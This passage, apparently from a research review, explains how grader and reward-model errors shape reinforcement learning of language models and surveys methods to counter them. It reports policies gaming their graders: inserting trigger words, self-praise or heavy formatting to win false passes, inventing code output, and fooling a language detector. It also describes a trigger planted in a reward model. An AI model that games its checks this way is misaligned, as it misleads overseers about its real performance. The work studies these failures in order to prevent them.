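Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates, when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes. On those questions, the checker rewards the model's typical mistake and rejects the right answer, a pattern that no single error rate for the whole dataset can describe.

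### Noise-robust methods when errors follow features

Some methods try to identify the wrong labels instead of correcting for their average rate. RIME, a method for learning from preferences, treats a label as suspect if it strongly contradicts the current reward model. This works when errors are scattered, because the reward model learns mostly from the correct labels and the wrong ones stand out. If most labels for one kind of material are wrong, the reward model can learn the errors, making the correct labels look suspect. Errors on close calls are also hard to catch, because neither choice would strongly contradict the reward model.

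Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME on simulated bodies that learn to walk or run. A program compared pairs of short movements, and the researchers reversed between 10% and 40% of its labels, either at random or according to some feature. The table shows the final score with 40% of labels reversed, averaged over five runs.

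| Which labels were reversed | Running cheetah | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 309 | 120 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 270 | 360 |
| Pairs the reward model scored almost equally | 2 | 113 |
| Pairs chosen by a mixture of the last two rules | 0.04 | 170 |

The cheetah learned something from randomly corrupted labels but almost nothing when the errors fell where the reward model was uncertain. The walker often did better with feature-dependent errors than with random ones.

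Li and colleagues emphasise that, at a 10% error rate, feature-dependent errors were harder for RIME than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%). The count was 11 of 24 at a 20% error rate, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. Scores also varied a lot between runs, so many individual differences could be chance. The evidence supports the claim that RIME's success with random errors does not reliably carry over to feature-dependent ones, but not the claim that feature-dependent errors are always worse.

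They also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove errors. RIME came first in 6% of the cheetah tests, 37% of the walker tests and 44% of the tests with a four-legged body. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME did poorly on the cheetah but better than an average competitor on the other two.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, take a different approach. Their method, R³M, adds a separate adjustment to the Bradley-Terry model for each label:

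P(recorded choice) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score gap + δ)))

A positive δ accounts for a label that the scores make unlikely. The method adds a penalty of λ per unit of δ, so it uses the adjustment only for surprising labels, and no label can pull on the scores with a strength greater than λ. With λ at 0.3, a label that contradicts a two-point lead would pull with a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.88, while a label that agrees with the lead would be unaffected.

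Bukharin and colleagues prove that the method can recover the true scores if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the total. Their error bound contains a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels and n is the total. If a cue corrupts a fixed 5% of labels, s/n stays at 0.05 however many labels the developer collects, so the bound never shrinks to zero. The method may still help in practice. In simulated robot control, it outperformed standard training even when the labels came from a short-sighted rater who systematically gave too much weight to the end of each movement.

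Errors that depend on an input's features can also be almost harmless. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to compare pictures of a pole balanced on a cart. The model was wrong 45.8% of the time, yet a policy trained on its labels achieved a return of −201, where 0 would be perfect. A policy trained on labels with random errors at the same rate achieved −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical pictures, where a wrong choice matters little, and it was usually right about the large differences that determine whether the pole falls.

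### A shift in ratings that did less harm than random labels

One experiment appears to contradict the idea that systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on comparisons with seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns which score differences separate one level from the next. They corrupted some of the labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench, the set of better and worse answers described earlier.

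| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm, while replacing every label at random reduced accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing. (Accuracy was higher with all labels moved than with 75% moved, so differences of a few points are probably chance.)

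The one-level moves that Afsharrad and colleagues call "systematic shift noise" are a mild form of random noise, because each label was equally likely to move up or down, whatever the answers were. The moves therefore had no consistent bias for the learned boundaries to absorb, contrary to the researchers' suggestion.

The one-point moves did little harm because they rarely changed which answer the label favored. A label of +1 could become 0 or +2 but not negative, so no preference reversed. At worst, a slight preference became a tie or a tie became a slight preference. Replacing every label at random reverses about 43% of the preferences, because three of the seven possible labels have the opposite sign.

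The experiment therefore compares small errors with large ones rather than systematic errors with random ones. A grader that always moved its rating one level towards the first answer would test systematic error better. The model in this experiment might handle that shift less well, because its boundaries for preferring the first answer have to mirror those for preferring the second, and the shift would break that symmetry.

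## What a model learns from contradictory verdicts

Suppose a grader passes formal answers and fails casual ones when a certain remark is present, and does the opposite when it is absent. The remark is present half the time. If it is in the grader's instructions, which aren't part of the policy's input, each style passes half the time, so the verdicts cancel out and training favors neither style. If the remark is in the user's prompt, the same inconsistent grading reinforces a rule the policy can learn, which is to write formally when the remark appears and casually when it doesn't. A policy that follows this rule passes every time.

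A cue in the answer gives the policy another option, because the policy writes the answer and can put the cue there.

| Where the cue is | Example | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's instructions | A false note from an expert | Nothing about the cue, though the signal may weaken |
| The prompt | The user's race or gender | To answer differently when the cue appears |
| The answer | A favoured word or layout | To produce the cue |

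### Cues that only the grader receives

A note that lowers every score in a group by the same amount has no effect under GRPO, because the group mean falls by that amount too. The result changes if the developer turns scores into passes and failures. For example, suppose the pass mark is 7 and the grader would normally score four answers 9, 9, 5 and 5 out of 10. If a note lowers every score by 3, the rewards change from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 0, 0, and all four advantages become zero. The policy learns nothing from this prompt, but the note doesn't push it in a wrong direction. If the note appears on every prompt of one kind, the policy cannot improve at that kind of task.

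When the note reaches individual answers at random, it weakens the signal as random noise does. Errors on single answers can do more harm than errors on whole groups. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing the verdicts on up to 15% of groups left the policy's best score within 2 points of its score in a run without errors, while reversing only 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

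Groups whose answers should all get the same verdict are a likely reason. If the grader wrongly fails all eight correct answers in a group, there is no update. If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, at least one of the eight fails 57% of the time, and a lone failure gets a large negative advantage.

These experiments reversed verdicts artificially. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet studied how errors by graders of AI agents affect training, so researchers can still only calculate how a false expert note would affect a policy.

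### Cues in the prompt

A policy tends to use a cue in its prompt if the cue predicts the reward, even if the cue is irrelevant to the task. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports experiments on models trained to rate image quality. In some training runs, a cue in the prompt was correlated with the rating people had given the image. The cue could be as arbitrary as a letter A or B, or an irrelevant repeated sentence. Models trained this way did better when the correlation held and worse than a control when the researchers reversed it.

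The control models received the same cues, assigned independently of image quality. Some cues, such as a description of the image's source, had already influenced the model before training. Training with independently assigned cues reduced the shift they caused to less than 0.01, while training with correlated cues raised it above 1.3. A cue that the model can read therefore need not do lasting harm if it is unrelated to the reward.

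An ordinary test can miss this kind of dependence. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes models trained with an annotation that pointed to the correct answer with varying reliability. The more reliable the annotation was in training, the more often the trained model followed it when it was misleading. Yet accuracy without the annotation stayed high on two question sets, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

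In both cases, the researchers made the cue informative during training. A grader can create a similar correlation by preferring different answers depending on who is asking. Demir and colleagues found this effect in a study published in October 2026. They first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 prompts from conversations with no reference to people, to limit any sensitivity to race or gender. They then trained it with GRPO on the prompt pairs described earlier, using only those in which race or gender should not affect the answer. An existing reward model, Skywork, supplied the scores.

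After 1,000 steps, the policy's answers to unrelated prompts earned higher rewards, but it treated different groups less equally. The gap between groups grew on a test of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Three language models also scored the open-ended answers, and the scores fell on all four criteria: whether the substance, tone and assumptions about ability would have been the same for another group, and whether the answers avoided unrequested comments about race or gender.

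One of the trained models described the job of a "male change management executive" in general terms, but included "gender expertise" in the job when the executive was female. It did this despite extra training meant to make its answers consistent.

To test whether the reward model contributed, Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under both versions of a prompt. They used only answers without gendered or racial words that would need changing. The table shows how much higher the score was under the prompt naming a white person or a man.

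| Difference in the prompt | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| White rather than black | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male rather than female | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Each row combines two effects. The average of the two figures, about 0.24 in both rows, measures a general preference for the white or male prompt. Half the difference between them, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, measures the bonus an answer gets when scored under the prompt it was written for. For race, 0.24 + 0.09 gives the 0.33 in the first column and 0.24 − 0.09 gives the 0.15 in the second.

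The general preference cancels under GRPO, because all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt. Demir and colleagues argue that the bonus does not cancel, since it shows that the reward model prefers content tailored to the person named. But the bonus affects training only if some answers in a group are more tailored than others, because a bonus that every answer earned equally would also cancel. Some answers probably are more tailored, but the average bonus doesn't measure how much they differ.

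The experiment also has no run with a reward model whose scores are unaffected by race and gender, so it can't show how much of the change came from the reward model. The starting model, unlike an ordinary chatbot, had never been fine-tuned on conversations about people, so it had more room to diverge. BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias, showed no deterioration, which is a reason to test open-ended answers as well.

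A policy may learn a weaker version of its reward model's preference. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to favour a distinctive kind of answer when a trigger appeared in a document supplied with the prompt. On two datasets, the trigger raised the reward for such answers by 0.48 and 0.53. In the trained policy, the effect was only about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17–23% as large. The paper attributes this drop to the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. A reward model trained without the documents showed almost no such preference, as we would expect if it could not connect the trigger to the labels.

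### Cues in the answer

When the cue is part of the answer, reinforcing the answer also reinforces the cue. Suppose a grader is meant to judge correctness but is swayed by confident wording. It fails a correct answer that sounds hesitant and passes a wrong one that sounds confident.

| Answer | Wording | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Confident | 1 | +1 |
| Correct | Hesitant | 0 | −1 |
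| Wrong | Confident | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Hesitant | 0 | −1 |

The update pushes the hesitant correct answer down as hard as the hesitant wrong one. The average advantage is zero for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, so this group provides no push towards correctness. The average advantage is +1 for confident answers and −1 for hesitant ones. A random error could produce the same four rewards, but it would probably favour different wording in the next group. The grader's preference for confidence favours the same wording every time, so its effects add up.

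*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested how such errors affect a complete training run. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and still track the policy's true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 problems per step and four answers per problem.

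The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 new problems after training. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo answered 16.2% correctly at the level of randomness used in training.

| Errors added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Half of correct answers fail at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
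| Correct answers fail if they contain a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers fail if they lack that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Wrong answers pass if they are within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any answer containing "python" passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Randomly passing half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 percentage points. Passing wrong answers that contained the word "Certainly" lowered it by 21.3 points, and passing those that contained "python" destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Egashira and colleagues call these outcomes a delay, a plateau and a collapse. "Delay" is optimistic for some OLMo runs. Randomly failing half of all correct answers left OLMo 13.5 points below the clean run after 500 steps, which are too few to show whether it would have caught up.

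Wrongly failing certain formats did little harm because the policy could avoid them and still had to solve the problem to earn a reward. In a more extreme test, the checker failed every answer in English, so it rejected almost all correct answers at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the program that detected the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

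### Why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse

Once every answer contains a trigger word, every answer passes, so the advantages are all zero and the policy stops learning. The model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually worked through the sum correctly, so its accuracy was already fairly high when learning stopped. Qwen kept the ability to solve the problems but used it less reliably. Given 16 attempts per problem, it still solved 90.0% of them at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

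The model rewarded for inserting the word "python" also began to write Python-like code and invent the output, since it couldn't run the code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

The policy could abandon correct working even though correct answers still pass. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers that use invented code, followed by one correct and one wrong answer that use ordinary working. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which give advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. The average advantage is +0.58 for code and −0.58 for ordinary working, so the update favours code even though only ordinary working produced a correct answer.

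Egashira and colleagues measure this difference between triggers with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t, it is

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

An answer's true advantage is the one it would have received from a perfect checker. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0, and a phrase that appears only in the wrong answers has −1.

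To test the idea, the researchers sampled 10,240 answers from OLMo before training and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of them. They then trained about 60 separate models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of their examples show the main pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers at the start | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
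| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau whether or not they were common. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but only "reason step by", the more common phrase, caused a collapse, in which the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" disappeared, probably because the policy learned to solve the sums before it had produced the phrase often enough to benefit from it.

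Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as accuracy dropping in line with conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The four examples don't fit that formula, since "Let me verify" has the second-lowest product and the best result. Frequency seems to determine whether the model learns a harmful trigger, rather than how large the trigger's effect is.

A grader swayed by a cue only some of the time may do much less damage. When "python" earned a false pass 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. The reason may be that a word that works half the time earns more reward than solving the sums when the policy gets 20% of them right, but less when it gets 80% right. If the word always works, solving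 the sums can never earn more reward than using it.

The checker's error rate at the start also predicted the outcome poorly. The researchers halved the range of nearly correct answers that the checker accepted by allowing only those on one side of the true value. The checker then made fewer errors, but the policy ended up worse, especially with OLMo, probably because the one-sided range pushed it to overestimate or underestimate.

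The main results held with other random seeds, two other algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but they depended on what the policy already tended to write. An instruction-trained version of Qwen never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect on it. All the experiments used one kind of arithmetic, with errors the researchers had designed.

### Known biases added to a rubric grader

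Language models that apply rubrics have many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge checked for a single irrelevant feature, and each answer that had it received a bonus of 0.5. The researchers could then compare the total reward with the rubric score alone.

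The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with a bias toward each of four features in turn: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed layout. The table gives the training step at which the policy began to exploit each bias, defined as the point where the total reward had moved away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The number in brackets is an odds ratio, explained below.

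| Rewarded feature | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Blessings | Never | 68 (1.02) |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |
| Fixed layout | 301 (0.86) | Never |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 10% of good answers and 20% of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 means the feature was unrelated to quality.

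Within each task, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces features that occur with good answers, but at first does little to reinforce those that occur with poor ones. This agrees with the arithmetic experiment, where a rare phrase associated with wrong answers disappeared. But the pattern is based on six runs, and the researchers give no odds ratios for the two biases the policy never exploited. They suspect the policy hardly ever produced those features, so it had little chance to learn to exploit the bonus.

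After exploitation began, every feature except the fixed layout spread quickly. The layout was also the hardest to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the layout and at least 95% with the others. Raising the bonus did not make the layout spread faster.

The bias also made the policy less capable. Its score on health questions rose from 42.8 to 47.4 with the unbiased reward but fell to 36.1 when self-praise earned a bonus. On a test of instruction following, its score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 with the unbiased reward but fell to 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. However, the policy trained with the bonus scored slightly higher than the one trained without it on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5), a general test in which another language model picks the better answer. The researchers suspect that this judge shares some of the preferences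 that the policy had learned to exploit.

### Errors that nobody planted

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the errors came from ordinary graders. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) checking each rubric criterion. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how many of the grader's newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected.

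| Grader and subject | First measurement | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

The weak grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, so the policy was gaining rewards for something other than quality. HealthBench, a separate medical test, supports this. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy continued to improve. The rising share does not by itself prove growing exploitation, because the grader's ordinary mistakes make up more of what remains as a policy runs out of real improvements.

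Most of the wrongly credited criteria came from careless checking rather than an irrelevant cue. The grader gave credit for part of a list, for a claim it inferred but the answer never made, or for a statement that was only on the right general topic. A policy can still learn to produce these features. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have found more opportunities for the same errors rather than new kinds.

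Even an accurate grader can reinforce the wrong behaviour if the rubric is incomplete. With the strong medical grader, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised faults. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

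A policy can also find a weakness in a grader whose verdicts look very stable. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o as the grader. After about 400 steps, the grader's scores rose abruptly, including on SimpleQA, a set of questions the policy had never trained on.

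The policy had learned a style with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections titled "Key context". At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's SimpleQA answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The training curve had reached about 95%, and Su doesn't explain the difference. When GPT-4o graded the same answers five times, 95–97% got the same grade in every run, so rerunning the grader would have suggested that it was reliable.

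To check that layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add structure to other models' answers without changing their content. Their scores rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. The same reformatting lowered the score of the policy that had already learned the style by 4 points on HotpotQA, which fits the explanation, but raised it by 10 on SimpleQA, about as much as for the others. Reformatting with a stronger model lowered that policy's scores on both sets.

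The reformatting test may be flawed, because the model that adds the headings could also correct an answer or supply a missing fact. The stronger model raised the other policies' scores more, as we would expect if this happened. Checking the rewritten answers against the reference answers would have shown whether it did. The gap between 31.3% and 6.7% doesn't depend on this test, so there is still good evidence that the policy misled the grader.

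GPT-4o's verdicts on HotpotQA made up the whole reward in four of the 16 runs and part of it in eight, but only one of these 12 runs found the weakness.

### Error structure and error rate

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023, is an early statement that an inconsistent grader produces a worse policy. It used pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B picked the matching answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.8% for people.

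The researchers then trained one policy with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model trained on such pairs. On 500 questions, human raters preferred the second policy's answers 42.2% of the time and the first's 31.1%. The second policy's answers were more useful but hardly more factual.

Inconsistency in this work means failing to react to a change that matters, which is the opposite of reacting to an irrelevant cue. The better reward model had also received extra training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of consistency from that of general skill. Later experiments can deliberately introduce a specific error and track the behaviour it reinforces.

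Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 such studies that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. One judge accepted answers that contained only the opening words of a line of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit do more harm than random errors but less than exploitable ones. When researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own typical mistakes, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points at 10% replacement and by 9.8 points at full replacement.

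The error rate still matters. In one set of experiments, graders that were right at most 81% of the time left a policy worse than before training, while those right at least 92% of the time improved it. The same error rate can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with verdicts reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when verdicts were reversed on 30%.

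The claim is also somewhat circular. Gupta and Joshi call a false pass exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it, but in many cases the only way to find out is to train the policy. The claim is more useful when a measurement taken before training, such as conditional advantage or the odds ratio, predicts the outcome. So far, only a few controlled experiments have tested such measures.

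The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. The reliance on Qwen is a problem because Qwen models can improve on some tests even when the rewards are meaningless. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

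Researchers disagree about why a Qwen model appears to tolerate bad verdicts on an old mathematics test, but it may be recalling problems it had already seen. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

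## Making verdicts independent of irrelevant cues

The simplest way to stop a cue from changing verdicts is to hide it from the grader. Deleting the sentence about the expert would have prevented the grader's reversal on the database migration. When a developer can't hide the cue, they can average verdicts over several versions of it, train the grader to ignore it, or change how the policy learns from the verdicts.

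### Hiding the cue

Some cues are easy to hide from the grader. The prompt can leave out what will happen to a model after grading, because that is not evidence about the model's answer. It can also leave out authors' names and dates, unless the criterion makes them relevant. Hiding the verdicts on other items takes more compute, because each item then needs its own prompt with its own copy of the instructions.

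Other cues are impossible to hide. One of two answers has to come first, and the grader's instructions have to be worded somehow. Apologies, headings and typing errors are part of the answer. A program can sometimes convert answers to a standard form, for example by removing headings or turning 1/2 into 0.5. But a language model that rewrites an answer to remove its tone may also add or correct facts, and the grader would then be judging a different answer.

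Hiding a reviewer's note removes evidence as well as bias. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the note always contradicted the grader's first verdict, so the note was right whenever the grader had been wrong. When they tested possible repairs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note alone made 18% of correct verdicts wrong but corrected 30% of wrong ones. Hiding the note would have prevented the corrections along with the new errors.

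### Telling the grader not to defer

The four repairs tested all leave the note in place. The warning is one sentence in the grader's instructions, which says that any earlier verdict may be unreliable or adversarial and that the grader should reach its own conclusion. The checklist makes the grader work out the task's requirements and cite something it observed for each. The learned guidance is a short set of rules distilled from the grader's past runs, such as verifying claims before trusting them. In the audit, a further pass without tools overturns any failing verdict that doesn't cite a specific observed fault.

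The last column below is calculated for a grader that is right on 75% of items without a note, about Sonnet's rate in the main experiment. The calculation assumes that the repairs don't affect verdicts on items without a note.

| Repair | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected | Change in accuracy caused by the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −6.0 points |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | −0.8 |
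| Learned guidance | 8% | 13% | −2.8 |
| Audit of failures | 16% | 29% | −4.8 |
| Checklist | 16% | 19% | −7.3 |

The warning worked best and required almost no extra resources. It removed 72% of the harmful reversals and 60% of the helpful corrections, although Brown and colleagues emphasise that it removed more helpful corrections than harmful reversals in percentage points (18 against 13). The checklist may have been worse than no repair, but the difference of 1.3 points could be chance.

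The best way to handle a note depends on how often notes are right when they contradict the grader. If the rates in the table stayed the same, hiding the note would give the highest accuracy when such notes are right less than 29% of the time. Showing it with a warning would be best between 29% and 42%, and showing it without a warning would be best above 42%. In the calculation above, the notes are right only 25% of the time, but a competent human reviewer's notes would probably be right more often.

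Brown and colleagues call their results an optimistic bound, because they wrote the warning and the learned guidance knowing what kind of cue the grader would face. They also found that only about a third of the helpful corrections came from better investigation. In the rest, the grader investigated no better and reached the right verdict only because the note was right. They conclude that a grader should treat a note as a claim to check and accept it only if its own investigation agrees. Telling the grader what to check, without passing on the reviewer's verdict, might encourage this. In their earlier comparison, notes asking the grader to check for errors had about a third of the effect of notes asserting that the errors were present.

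### Averaging over the cue

A developer who can't remove the effect of answer order can grade each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. If a grader always picks the first answer, each answer gets one vote and the pair is a tie. The tie removes the contradiction but doesn't show which answer is better. Grading both orders also doubles the grader's work. In the tests of order on JudgeBench described earlier, swapping the answers reversed between 2% and 38% of verdicts, so the least stable grader would lose more than a third of its comparisons to ties.

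When a grader's verdict flips after two answers swap places, the developer can record the pair as a tie or discard it. A tie, like two opposite labels, pulls the answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry model together, so any lead one answer already has will shrink. That is right if the answers are equally good, but wrong if the grader was only reacting to their order. Discarding the pair doesn't change the lead, but it leaves fewer close comparisons to learn from.

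Averaging scores can keep information that averaging verdicts loses. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 points, and the grader adds 2 points to whichever answer comes first. A leads by 2.5 when it comes first and trails by 1.5 when it comes second. The two verdicts cancel, but A's average lead is 0.5, the true difference. This works only if the bonus is the same size whichever answer comes first.

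The same approach works for the wording of the instructions. Suppose the effect of wording on an item's score has a variance of 0.4 and chance variation between runs has a variance of 0.1. If the grader scores the item four times with one wording, the average score has a variance of 0.4 + 0.1/4 = 0.425. Scoring it once with each of four independently chosen wordings also takes four runs, but reduces the variance to (0.4 + 0.1)/4 = 0.125. Neither method corrects a mistake that the grader makes under every wording.

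Averaging can also favor an answer whose score depends heavily on the cue. Demir and colleagues tested averaging in training with a method called Reward Symmetrization. For two prompts that differ only in race or gender, it scores each answer under its own prompt and again under the other prompt, after a program has swapped words such as "she" and "he". The reward is the average of the two scores, so an answer that scores 10 and 2 beats one that scores 5 and 5, even though its score depends more on race or gender. The trained policy used fewer stereotypes, but it added paragraphs of unrequested comment about race or gender. The researchers suspect that the reward model gave such comments high scores under both prompts.

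### Training the grader to ignore rewording

Training can make the grader itself less sensitive. Wu and colleagues, who built the reWordBench tests of small edits, trained a reward model on human ratings with an added penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score − human rating)² + α(score − paraphrase's score)²

They set α to 10. Suppose people rate an answer 4. A model that scores the answer 4 and its paraphrase 3 has a loss of 0 + 10 = 10, while a model that scores both 3.5 has a loss of 0.25. The penalty therefore favours a small, consistent error over a score that is right for only one wording.

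The table shows how often the reward model ranked the better answer higher, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Part of the benchmark | Original answers | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

With the penalty, altering the answers lowered accuracy on difficult chat by 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.6. But about half of this improvement came from lower accuracy on the original answers. On safety questions, the model became less accurate on both versions. Wu and colleagues argue that overfitting inflates accuracy on the original benchmark, so accuracy on altered answers is the better guide to quality. By that measure, the penalty raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points on three parts of the benchmark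 and lowered it by 2 on safety.

The penalty used only paraphrases, but it helped more with other alterations. On difficult chat, the loss caused by paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), while the average loss from all other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. This is possibly because the penalty also narrows the gap between good and bad answers, so a small difference between paraphrases can still change the ranking.

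The new reward model was also better at choosing answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, or its picks were used to train a policy, a language model judge chose the new reward model's results in up to 59% of cases.

### Training on changes that matter as well

A penalty on all score differences may teach a reward model to overlook real differences, especially if some paraphrases change the content. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) addresses this with CROME, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pairs to ordinary preference data. The first kind pairs an answer with a version in which a language model has improved or damaged one relevant quality, such as accuracy, and the better version is labeled as preferred. The second kind puts two answers under an unrelated question. Since neither answers it, the pair is labeled a tie,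 however much the two differ in length or style.

The preference pairs use the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie, the loss is

−½[log P(A preferred) + log P(B preferred)]

This loss is lowest when the scores are equal. It equals the average loss from two opposite labels on the same pair, so CROME deliberately pushes the scores towards equality, as contradictory labels do by accident.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. CROME outperformed both the ordinary model and RRM on 21 of 23 reWordBench alterations. However, CROME lost 19.8% of its accuracy between the original benchmark and the altered one, and RRM lost 21.5%, so most of CROME's advantage over RRM came from better general judgment. On difficult chat, RRM was more accurate in three of the six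 comparisons that Srivastava and colleagues report.

The method doesn't need a list of irrelevant cues, which nobody could complete, but it does need a language model to identify the relevant qualities. If that model mistakes citations for a sign of accuracy, the artificial pairs will teach the same mistake. The ties also show only that style doesn't matter when both answers miss the question, which may not fully carry over to answers that address it. Adding ties did improve accuracy over using the other artificial pairs alone. The best results on altered answers came from ties between relevant answers, which a language model made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping much of the worse answer's style.

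### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

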